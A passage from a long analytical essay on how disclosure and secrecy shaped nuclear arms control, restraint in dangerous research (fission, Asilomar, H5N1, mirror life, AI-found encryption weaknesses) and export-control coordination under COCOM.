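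The timing does not fit especially well. Khrushchev's colleagues approved the plan in May 1962, seven months after the speech. That February, his commanders had told him that their new missiles took far longer to prepare for launch than the American Minuteman, so the Americans might destroy them on the ground. He also said the deployment was meant to protect Cuba, where the United States had backed a failed invasion in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow Fidel Castro. And he had always known how few missiles he had, so he learned from the speech only that the Americans knew too.

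That was still a loss, since the bluff had given Khrushchev some of the leverage that real missiles would have. The speech probably contributed to his decision to put missiles in Cuba, but he would have had most of the same reasons without it. It can't explain much of the easing of the Berlin dispute either, because he had dropped his deadline for a settlement four days earlier.

Khrushchev's false boasts about Soviet missiles clearly fed the arms race. Nobody outside the Soviet Union could check them, and the United States sped up its own missile programmes in response.

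### Why the Americans kept building

Satellites revealed the true size of the Soviet missile force in 1961, but the United States did not reverse the buildup Kennedy had ordered that spring. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines. One reason was that a missile force takes years to build, so McNamara was planning for what the Soviet Union might have in 1966. He said in 1967 that the United States would have built fewer missiles if it had known more about Soviet plans.

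Domestic politics also mattered. Kennedy had promised to close the missile gap, and the Air Force wanted about 3,000 Minutemen. By several accounts, some White House advisers thought a few hundred would be enough, but McNamara judged that Congress would not accept fewer than about 1,000. There was also no agreed limit that would have obliged Washington to stop, so the satellite pictures only documented that the Soviets had fewer missiles than feared and did not restrain the American build-up.

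The Soviet Union then built the missiles that Khrushchev had only claimed to have, and overtook the United States in long-range land-based missiles in about 1970. After the Cuban crisis, a Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, had told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to them again.

### Three inspections or seven

The two governments were meanwhile negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments outside a country could detect explosions in the air, under water or in space, but could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. A complete ban therefore seemed to need inspectors. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Khrushchev believed that American negotiators had already told his side that three would be enough, and he resented the higher number.

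Both proposed numbers of inspections were political judgements about how much doubt was tolerable, not the results of a calculation. Either would have let inspectors visit only some of the tremors that seismologists couldn't identify. American opponents of a ban correctly pointed out that a cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavern. Digging the cavern unnoticed would have been hard, but supporters and opponents of a ban made very different assumptions about how hard. Khrushchev thought inspectors would be spies.

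The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which had been spreading radioactive fallout, but not underground. It needed no inspectors, and outside monitoring helped because the United States and the Soviet Union each knew that the other would notice a violation. Both countries still carried out more tests after 1963 than before, and Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, judges that the treaty did little to slow the growth of their arsenals.

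Scientists kept working on how to detect underground nuclear tests even though their governments had not agreed on a ban. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing detection methods, and negotiators used much of its work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has still not entered into force.

### Counting from orbit

Satellites made it possible to avoid the argument over inspectors, as long as a treaty limited only what satellites could see. In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson wrote secretly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that both countries were about to spend colossal sums without making themselves safer. Perkovich's *No Losers* traces the first strategic arms talks, known as SALT, to that letter.

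The 1972 agreements, together called SALT I, limited defences against missiles and froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Silos and submarines are large and take a long time to build, so each side could count the other's by satellite. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. Coe and Vaynman found that most Cold War agreements likewise covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

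The Soviet delegation did not supply figures for its own forces. The Americans provided numbers for both sides, and a Soviet general, Nikolai Ogarkov, asked an American officer not to discuss such details in front of Soviet diplomats, who did not know them. The Soviet Union provided its own totals in the next round of talks, which ended in 1979. Its chief negotiator reportedly joked that this had repealed 400 years of Russian history.

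SALT I limited the building of launchers but not the number of warheads. Both countries accepted the freeze on launchers because they trusted satellites to verify it. Satellite images showed silos but not how many warheads each missile carried, and both countries were learning to fit several on each. The United States had proposed banning multiple warheads in 1970, but Moscow refused the inspections that the proposal required. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled over the next decade, and the Soviet number grew even faster.

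Outside monitoring could also get a violation corrected. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet Union claimed it was for tracking spacecraft. The United States refused to conclude the next arms treaty until the radar came down, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it.

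### Letting inspectors in

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty opened American and Soviet missile bases and factories to inspectors. It banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but only for those two countries, as Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) points out. Each side declared how many missiles it had and where they were. Inspectors checked the declarations, watched the missiles being destroyed, and kept a permanent post at the gate of one missile plant in each country. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

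Several things had changed since 1963. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted to spend less on weapons and thought Soviet secrecy was frightening the West into spending more. In 1986 he let American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site, and that September his government agreed to inspections of large military exercises in Europe. Satellites had also made secrecy less valuable, since their photographs already showed much of what an inspector would see at a missile base. And because the missiles were going to be scrapped, showing them carried less risk.

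The Americans also had secrets to protect. President Reagan's negotiators had demanded inspections almost anywhere and at any time. When Moscow seemed ready to agree, American intelligence agencies and arms manufacturers realised that Soviet inspectors would enter their buildings, and Washington reduced its demands. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers accepted inspections only in the rare cases where the danger of revealing too much was fairly mild, and this case fits their argument.

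START I, signed in 1991, applied similar methods to long-range weapons. It capped each side at 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, well below what either had. Woolf notes that cuts like these came as relations improved and both governments decided they could manage with fewer weapons, then wrote the reductions into treaties. On that account, the decision to cut came before the disclosure. But if Gorbachev had promised cuts without letting anyone check them, the US Senate probably would not have ratified the treaty. Both treaties are cases of restraint in which disclosure played a supporting role.

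Disclosure was much less effective against Russia's later violation of the INF Treaty. The treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the accusation and deployed the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Perkovich suggests that a country may cheat when the balance of forces has shifted against it since it signed. Gorbachev had given up a radar because he wanted the next treaty. President Putin, who had complained for years that the INF Treaty did not bind China or other neighbours, had no comparable reason to give way.

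### How New START worked

New START, which replaced START I and came into force in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. The last limit was meant to stop either side from keeping spare launchers that it could quickly load.

Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia sent each other a full count of their strategic nuclear forces twice a year. Every missile and bomber covered by the treaty had its own identification number, and each side notified the other when one moved between bases or went in for repairs. By early 2023 they had exchanged about 25,000 notices.

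Each side could also make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. At a missile base, the hosts first stated how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, which the hosts opened so they could count the warheads under a cover that hid their design. If a country understated the number on many of its missiles, the inspectors had a fair chance of picking one of them. The two countries made more than 300 inspections and met the treaty's limits on time in 2018.

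Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine. *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (Isachenkov, 2023) reported that Moscow would no longer share information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests. The next day Moscow said it would keep giving those notices under an older agreement. In response to the Russian cutoff, the United States stopped sending its own data.

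Both countries nevertheless said they would respect the limits, and Russia broadly did. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes American findings, made without inspections, that Russia did not exceed them on a large scale, although it may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of 2024. The limits thus outlasted the disclosure by three years, which suggests that the exchanges had not been holding the numbers down. Each country had planned its new missiles and submarines on the assumption that the limits would continue, and adding warheads takes money and skilled people that both lack.

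Openness reduced doubt while it lasted. If American inspectors had still been counting Russian warheads in 2024, the State Department would probably not have had to write that Russia "may have" exceeded the warhead limit.

### Since the limits ended

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without inspections. President Trump called this a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had given no formal reply when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* reported that it was unclear that month whether the two countries had privately agreed not to add warheads.

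Both could add them fairly quickly, because they had met the limits partly by putting fewer warheads on each missile than it can carry. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many more each could deploy:

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | up to 400, over several years | about 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500, over many months | 200 to 300 |
| Bombers | up to 800, in days or weeks | hundreds |

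The US submarine figure is what the federation considers realistic. Filling every missile would add as many as 900 warheads but would leave commanders unable to fire a small number of warheads at a time.

The United States has publicly gone further than Russia in its preparations. A 2025 law set aside $62 million to reopen launch tubes that the Navy had disabled to comply with the treaty, four on each missile submarine. In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, asked senators for more capacity at sea than the Navy now plans. By his count, reported by Defense One (2026), today's 14 submarines have 280 tubes in total, and the 12 planned replacements would have 192.

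The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports on a Pentagon review in which officials want to rely more on short-range nuclear weapons and less on plans to destroy an enemy's long-range forces before it can use them. Those plans have long been a reason to match every new Russian or Chinese missile. Dropping them could remove part of the case for a larger strategic force, although it might also make a limited nuclear war easier to contemplate.

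Trump wants any new treaty to include China. On 19 November 2026 he met Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen, where they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. The Arms Control Today editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the same countries have held formal discussions on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results.

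It is too early to call this an arms race in which each side builds in response to what the other disclosed. If a race does begin, it may owe more to what the two have stopped disclosing, because military planners tend to assume high numbers when they can't check them.

### Open Skies

In 1955, Eisenhower had proposed a much simpler form of openness, in which the superpowers would exchange maps of their military sites and let each other photograph them from the air. Khrushchev rejected the proposal as spying. American flights would have revealed how weak Soviet long-range forces were at the time.

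In 1989, President George H. W. Bush revived the idea behind the Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002 with 26 members and later grew to 34. Its members made over 1,500 flights, which mattered most to the countries without spy satellites.

The flights did not stop anyone from using force. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, members flew over western Russia and Ukraine, and the pictures added to evidence that governments already had. Russia began limiting the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic, and the United States retaliated with its own restrictions. The United States left the treaty in November 2020 and Russia left in December 2021, two months before it invaded Ukraine.

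Perkovich includes Open Skies among the treaties that made European security more predictable, and the treaty may have calmed some worries in quieter years. But no member is known to have cut or cancelled a military programme because of what the flights revealed, so on the three-way test the treaty produced only documentation. It set no limits that the photographs could help enforce, which may be why both large members found it easy to leave.

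### Why China publishes no numbers

China has never published the size of its nuclear stockpile. Chinese officials usually give fairness as their reason for staying out of arms talks. Shen Jian, the country's disarmament ambassador, said in February 2026 that the United States and Russia have "special and primary responsibilities" to cut first. *Expiration of the New START Treaty* (Kacprzyk, 2026) cites estimates of about 3,700 American and 4,300 Russian warheads. The Pentagon put China's total at a little over 600 in 2024.

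The older reason for China's secrecy is military. For decades China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the whole of the United States, and they took hours to fuel. If China had declared their number and locations, an attacker would have known when it had found them all. An attacker that knew of 20 but couldn't rule out five more had to expect a few to survive and destroy some of its cities. Chinese strategists such as Li Bin, a physicist at Tsinghua University, have therefore argued that the weaker side should be open about its intentions but vague about its numbers. Since its first nuclear test, in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

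This secrecy can stabilise a rivalry, because a country that trusts its few hidden missiles to survive does not need to build hundreds more or fire early in a crisis. China's restraint over those decades supports the argument. But China was also poor for much of that time, and Mao Zedong thought a few bombs were enough, so secrecy was only one of several reasons for its small arsenal. Khrushchev had also kept Soviet weakness secret, but he claimed to be strong, and the Americans expanded their arsenal in response.

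When a state is vague about how many warheads it has, rivals can also imagine a large arsenal. In 2011 researchers at Georgetown University suggested that China might be hiding as many as 3,000 warheads in tunnels. Most specialists rejected that figure and thought China had about 240, and the United States did not expand its forces in response. A government that trusted its own estimates less might have reacted differently.

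China's case for secrecy has weakened as its arsenal has grown. In 2021 independent researchers used commercial satellite images to find about 300 new missile silos in the country's northern and western deserts. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Perkovich writes that China is expanding its arsenal partly because it wants to be able to survive an American attack, so Beijing may have concluded that hiding a small force was no longer enough. China did not announce the silos, and it has not said how many hold missiles.

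The discovery alarmed Washington. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, who directed arms control policy at the White House, said the United States might need more deployed weapons in the coming years unless its rivals changed course. President Biden's nuclear strategy that year did not order an increase, so the discovery had added to the pressure for an arms race without enlarging the American force.

China might be softening a little. Trump told Fox News on the morning of the Shenzhen summit that the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, and Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement that day left out the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any talks. China has not published a warhead total, but with 600 warheads, many of them on trucks and submarines, it has less to fear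 from doing so than a country with 20 missiles in fixed places, since the total would not tell an attacker where to aim.

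## Dangerous research: publishing, withholding and pausing

Scientists write papers so that others can repeat the work. A paper on a dangerous discovery might therefore help a rival build a weapon, whereas telling the rival that an arsenal holds 600 warheads doesn't. A scientist who makes such a discovery has to decide how much of it to reveal.

Scientists may disclose a hazard, a capability or a method. Disclosing a hazard means warning that something could cause harm, for example that a bomb powered by splitting atoms might be possible. Disclosing a capability means revealing that somebody can already cause that harm, as the United States did at Hiroshima. Disclosing a method means explaining how to do it. The boundaries blur in practice, because people who know that something works will spend years working out how, and they wouldn't spend those years on a guess.

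### Szilard's appeal, 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, worried about nuclear bombs before anyone knew how to split an atom. In 1935 he asked colleagues in Britain to share dangerous results only with nuclear physicists there, in America and perhaps in one or two other countries. They thought his ideas were unworkable and secrecy was alien to science. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, quotes his complaint that people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

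At the end of 1938 chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released enough new neutrons to split more atoms, a chain reaction would follow, and possibly an explosion. Szilard, by then in New York, wanted physicists to keep quiet about whether this happened. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Both men believed they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down something he thought probably wouldn't work and Szilard by assuming that it would.

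On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later without mentioning secrecy, and no cable came for weeks. In March the French published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same, and Fermi reluctantly asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers.

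Szilard and his friends then proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists and a competing laboratory in Washington agreed to help.

Joliot refused in early April. He believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep such a pact. If others published first, his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also thought private copies would soon reach Germany. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington laboratory had announced the same result, so the secret already seemed lost.

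The French then published an estimate that each split nucleus released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Three German scientists wrote to their government about uranium, and a British physicist decided to warn his own government. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

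This is a clear case of racing, but silence might have gained only a little time. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, found that the possibility of a hugely destructive bomb was common knowledge in 1939. Szilard was trying to hide the measurements that made that possibility credible.

### Self-censorship in 1940

Physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but American journals continued to publish on it. Szilard withheld his paper on how a reactor might work and asked a government committee to organise censorship, but the committee left the matter to the scientists.

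The most valuable result they withheld came from Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson, who found that carbon slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, as a reactor requires. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but he complied when a senior colleague asked. Later that year German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

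Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. He may overstate the effect of keeping it secret. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out that impurities had spoiled the measurement, but army officials apparently still preferred heavy water because purifying enough carbon looked too expensive. Germany also spent far less on its project than the United States did.

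In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published a discovery that pointed towards plutonium, without realizing it was relevant to bombs. Other physicists protested, some from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used his seat on a scientific committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee would pass sensitive papers to a small group and publish them later with their original dates, so that nobody lost credit. Within weeks American physicists had stopped publishing anything important on fission, although no law required it.

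Breit's plan resembled the one that had failed a year earlier, but circumstances had changed. France was falling to the German army, and Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months before. Breit also had an official position, whereas Joliot had thought he was hearing from two refugees with marginal positions at Columbia. The plan didn't depend on persuading foreign laboratories, since the British and French had already stopped publishing.

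Breit's committee protected nuclear methods by withholding papers, but the missing papers revealed that there was something to hide. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, noticed that papers on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He correctly concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet programme. Scientific Russia's short profile, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, presents this reasoning as what led to the Soviet bomb. *Bomb geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, instead credits Soviet spies, who had reported the British and American work soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. Flyorov's letter probably added little to their reports.

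### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a history of how it had built the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had asked the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write it. According to the Nuclear Museum, the history described the laboratories and production sites and explained the basic physics. Smyth and his colleagues wanted citizens to understand the new weapon. Groves also wanted it to make clear what the project's scientists could discuss in public.

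Soviet officials quickly had the report translated. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish compared the versions and found that the Russian one included a sentence the Americans had cut from their second edition. The sentence was about an unexpected problem that had nearly stopped the large American reactors from working. Somebody in Moscow had evidently compared the two American editions, so removing the sentence had drawn attention to it.

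People have argued ever since about how much the report helped. Groves thought readers could easily have learned the broad outline from newspapers. His critics replied that the outline was the valuable part, because a country that knows which ways of making bomb material succeeded needn't spend money on the ones that failed. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* argues instead that the report misled its readers by concentrating on the physics, which was relatively simple. Officials guarded other subjects more closely. Physicists at the University of Pennsylvania wrote a book working out the science behind the report, but security concerns delayed it for two years. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, they agreed to leave out implosion, the technique that sets off a plutonium bomb.

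The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was largely a copy of the American plutonium bomb, based on drawings and descriptions from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the original. The Smyth Report can't have mattered as much as the espionage, though it may have helped the many Soviet engineers who never saw the spies' material. The largest disclosure had come earlier, at Hiroshima, when every government learned that a bomb could work.

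### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried that the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer gene or resistance to antibiotics. Paul Berg of Stanford University had already put off one of his own experiments. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until they understood the risks better.

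Berg's group left the published method in print, disclosed a hazard and asked researchers to stop. As far as anyone knows, researchers outside secret state programmes did. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. They agreed to restart most of the work under precautions that increased with the estimated risk, including the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. They also agreed that researchers should not yet do the most dangerous experiments.

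Several things made the pause easy to follow. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and their leaders knew one another, so nobody could have published a forbidden experiment without colleagues noticing. The pause lasted only months, and researchers could expect it to end in rules that would let the work continue. On the last evening of the meeting, lawyers told participants that researchers could be personally liable if someone fell ill, and participants later recalled that this had focused their attention. Many also expected Congress to write harsher rules if they wrote none.

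In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants, so compliance then depended on funding rather than goodwill. Martin Cline, a researcher in Los Angeles, lost some of his funding after he tried an unapproved gene treatment on two patients abroad in 1980.

The organisers kept biological weapons and most ethical questions off the agenda, and critics have said that experts kept the discussion narrow enough to settle it themselves. They didn't entirely succeed, because in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, read about the risks and halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months, until a panel of residents approved it. The feared accidents did not happen over the following years, and the NIH relaxed its rules.

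### Two papers on bird flu

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. H5N1 seldom infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Fouchier described his result at a conference that September, so it was publicly known that the virus could be altered this way before either team had published its method.

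In December an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board had never asked for this before, and in 2005 it had supported full publication of research reconstructing the 1918 flu virus. In January Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments.

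Redaction was hard to carry out. Health officials in countries with bird flu wanted the details to watch for the same changes in wild viruses, but nobody had a system for deciding who should receive them. The US government also found no simple legal way to share the full papers only with selected scientists abroad. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, most of them flu specialists, favoured publishing in full.

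The advisory board reversed itself at the end of March, after the researchers revised their papers and made clear that the altered virus was less deadly to ferrets than press reports had implied. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result. Both papers appeared within three months, and nobody is known to have misused them.

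The researchers extended their pause to about a year, to give governments time to write rules. The US government began a longer pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers already doing them to stop voluntarily. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a panel to review risky proposals before funding them. The panel worked in private. It approved further work by both flu teams in 2018, and the public found out only when *Science* reported it the next year.

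A broader policy, which would have made universities screen far more research, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. It also gave officials 120 days to replace the policy, a deadline they missed. The order required a public record of such research, including privately funded work as far as the law allows. That would close a gap, because American restrictions have depended mainly on who funds the research, so companies using their own money have had little to report.

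### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists already knew how to edit embryos and had discussed the hazard in public. In 2015 an international meeting had declared it irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate.

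He Jiankui had kept the experiment secret from most people, but several American scientists knew about the plan or the pregnancy. Some told him they disapproved, but none alerted the authorities, and no institution was responsible for receiving such reports. He entered the study in a Chinese registry of clinical trials only in November 2018, long after the pregnancy had begun. A journalist at *MIT Technology Review* found the entry and published the story before He had planned to announce it.

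The exposure of He Jiankui's gene-edited babies had quick effects in China, where a court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019 and the legislature later made implanting gene-edited embryos a crime. It also seems to have stopped an imitator. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said publicly that he wanted to do something similar. Because he announced this before acting, officials could still refuse. The health ministry called the plan premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead.

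In March 2019 eighteen scientists, including some of the inventors of the gene-editing technique, called for a moratorium of about five years on using it to start pregnancies. Others thought that existing laws were enough, or that a moratorium would be hard to lift. The restraint may not last, since by late 2025 several American start-ups had said they were researching embryo editing, though US law still effectively prevented them from starting a pregnancy.

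### Mirror life

Most of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one. Scientists trying to do so hoped to learn about the origin of life and to make drugs that the body breaks down slowly.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread without natural enemies. They published a 300-page technical report at the same time and recommended that nobody try to create one unless new evidence showed it to be safe. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had held a US government grant for this research, gave up the work.

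Berg had warned about experiments that laboratories could already do, but the mirror-life group thought creating mirror life was at least ten years away. The delay made the warning safer to publish, since nobody could act on it soon, and meant that few people had careers or companies at stake. It also made the danger easier to doubt. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, compared a ban to outlawing the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later.

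"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" asked funders to make clear that they would not support work aimed at creating mirror bacteria. Philanthropists funded a new organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to continue the discussion, and scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Most researchers seem to accept that nobody should build the whole organism, but they disagree about how far research leading towards it should go. Making individual mirror molecules is useful and fairly harmless. A mirror ribosome, the machine that cells use to make proteins, would help drug companies but also bring a living mirror cell much closer.

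So far the warning has led to restraint, which has required little sacrifice. That restraint will be harder to maintain if someone finds a profitable use for the later steps, or if a government that took no part in the discussions decides to fund them.

### Weaknesses in encryption, 2026

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of widely used internet encryption while testing unreleased models. They said they had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

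On 30 November Anthropic published a different finding in full, a theoretical attack on some of the newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Outside cryptographers judged the attack impractical. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to switch to the newer encryption immediately, citing private reports from AI companies. The same day, the NSA and other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how even security experts struggled to judge the danger, while the price of bitcoin fell sharply.

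The joint statement named no vulnerable algorithm, but the companies said that the newer standards were unaffected because they rest on different mathematics, which implied that the problem lay in the older ones. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes more specific advice from Matthew Prince, who heads the internet company Cloudflare and had received a private briefing. He advised people to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older families. Users needed to know roughly this much to protect themselves, but it also showed anyone with a capable model where to look.

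Cryptographers have kept a method secret before. In the 1970s, designers at IBM discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers and strengthened a new American encryption standard against it. The NSA, which already knew the technique, asked them not to publish it. It stayed secret for about sixteen years, until two Israeli researchers rediscovered it and published it around 1990. But IBM could fix the standard before anyone used it, whereas today's older encryption is already in banks, phones and websites worldwide.

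*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this line of research, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear was that China might steal the results. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the NSA is considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptographic research and limits on what commercial AI users can do.

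Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argues against slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that researchers should withhold details that threaten systems in use until people have had time to respond. But she says that encryption has become trustworthy because people have spent decades openly trying to break it, and she doubts that anyone can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies that cite her have their own reasons to keep working.

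Her second argument is strong here, since two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other and a third, Google, was making similar progress. The government's worry about theft is also reasonable, because rivals can't steal a method from a laboratory that never looks for a weakness. A pause makes more sense if rivals are more likely to steal the method than to discover it themselves. Neither the companies nor the government has published enough for outsiders to judge which is more likely.

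Withholding the method gives everyone else time to change their encryption, but it can't protect messages that spies have already recorded to decrypt later. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027. Most organisations have less money and expertise, so the method may have to stay secret much longer.

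## Export controls: sharing information about sales

A country that can't build a dangerous machine may be able to buy one. Governments try to prevent this with export controls, which require companies to get permission before they sell certain goods abroad. A buyer turned down in one country can try another, so governments also tell each other which sales they have refused.

Each government uses a control list that describes goods by technical features such as the speed of a computer or the strength of a steel. A company that wants to sell a listed item applies for a licence and states what it is selling, who will use it and for what. Officials compare this with what they know about the buyer, and sometimes send someone to visit the site. In the United States, most dual-use applications go to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, whose rules give it nine days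 to ask for missing information. It then consults the Defense, State and Energy departments. If the government refuses a licence, it can notify its partners of the item, the buyer and the reason.

Most of the facts in an application come from the buyer and seller, who both want the sale to go ahead. Officials may also fail to share what they know. In 2025 GAO found that poor information-sharing and limited consultation between American agencies were weakening their reviews.

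### COCOM's veto

The United States and its allies began coordinating their export controls in January 1950 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) in Paris. They wanted to keep military technology from the Soviet Union, its allies and China. COCOM had no treaty, and members kept its lists of controlled goods secret. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, explains that secrecy spared European governments a public argument at home and possible Soviet retaliation.

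CoCom members agreed not to sell anything on the main list to a communist country unless every other member consented. Their representatives met each week to vote on exceptions. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) reports that they considered 1,087 requests in 1977 and refused 31. The United States objected to 30 of those 31. It also made more requests than any other member, largely because American companies led the world in computers.

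A refusal rate below 3 per cent understates the veto's effect, because companies seldom apply for a licence they expect to be refused. Governments also raised some difficult cases directly with each other, as Britain did when it wanted to sell Harrier jets to China. Members could sell without consent by claiming a national interest, but had done so only about 12 times in 30 years.

The information shared at the weekly meetings supported the veto. Every government that refused a sale gave up trade, but it could see that its neighbours weren't quietly taking the business. The arrangement worked less well when members disagreed about the Soviet threat. The CIA pointed out that the unanimity rule then let any one country obstruct the committee.

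The veto also depended on honest applications. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. It told the Japanese government that they were a simpler model, which needed no approval from COCOM. The other members learned about the sale after an employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to COCOM.

### Notices without a veto

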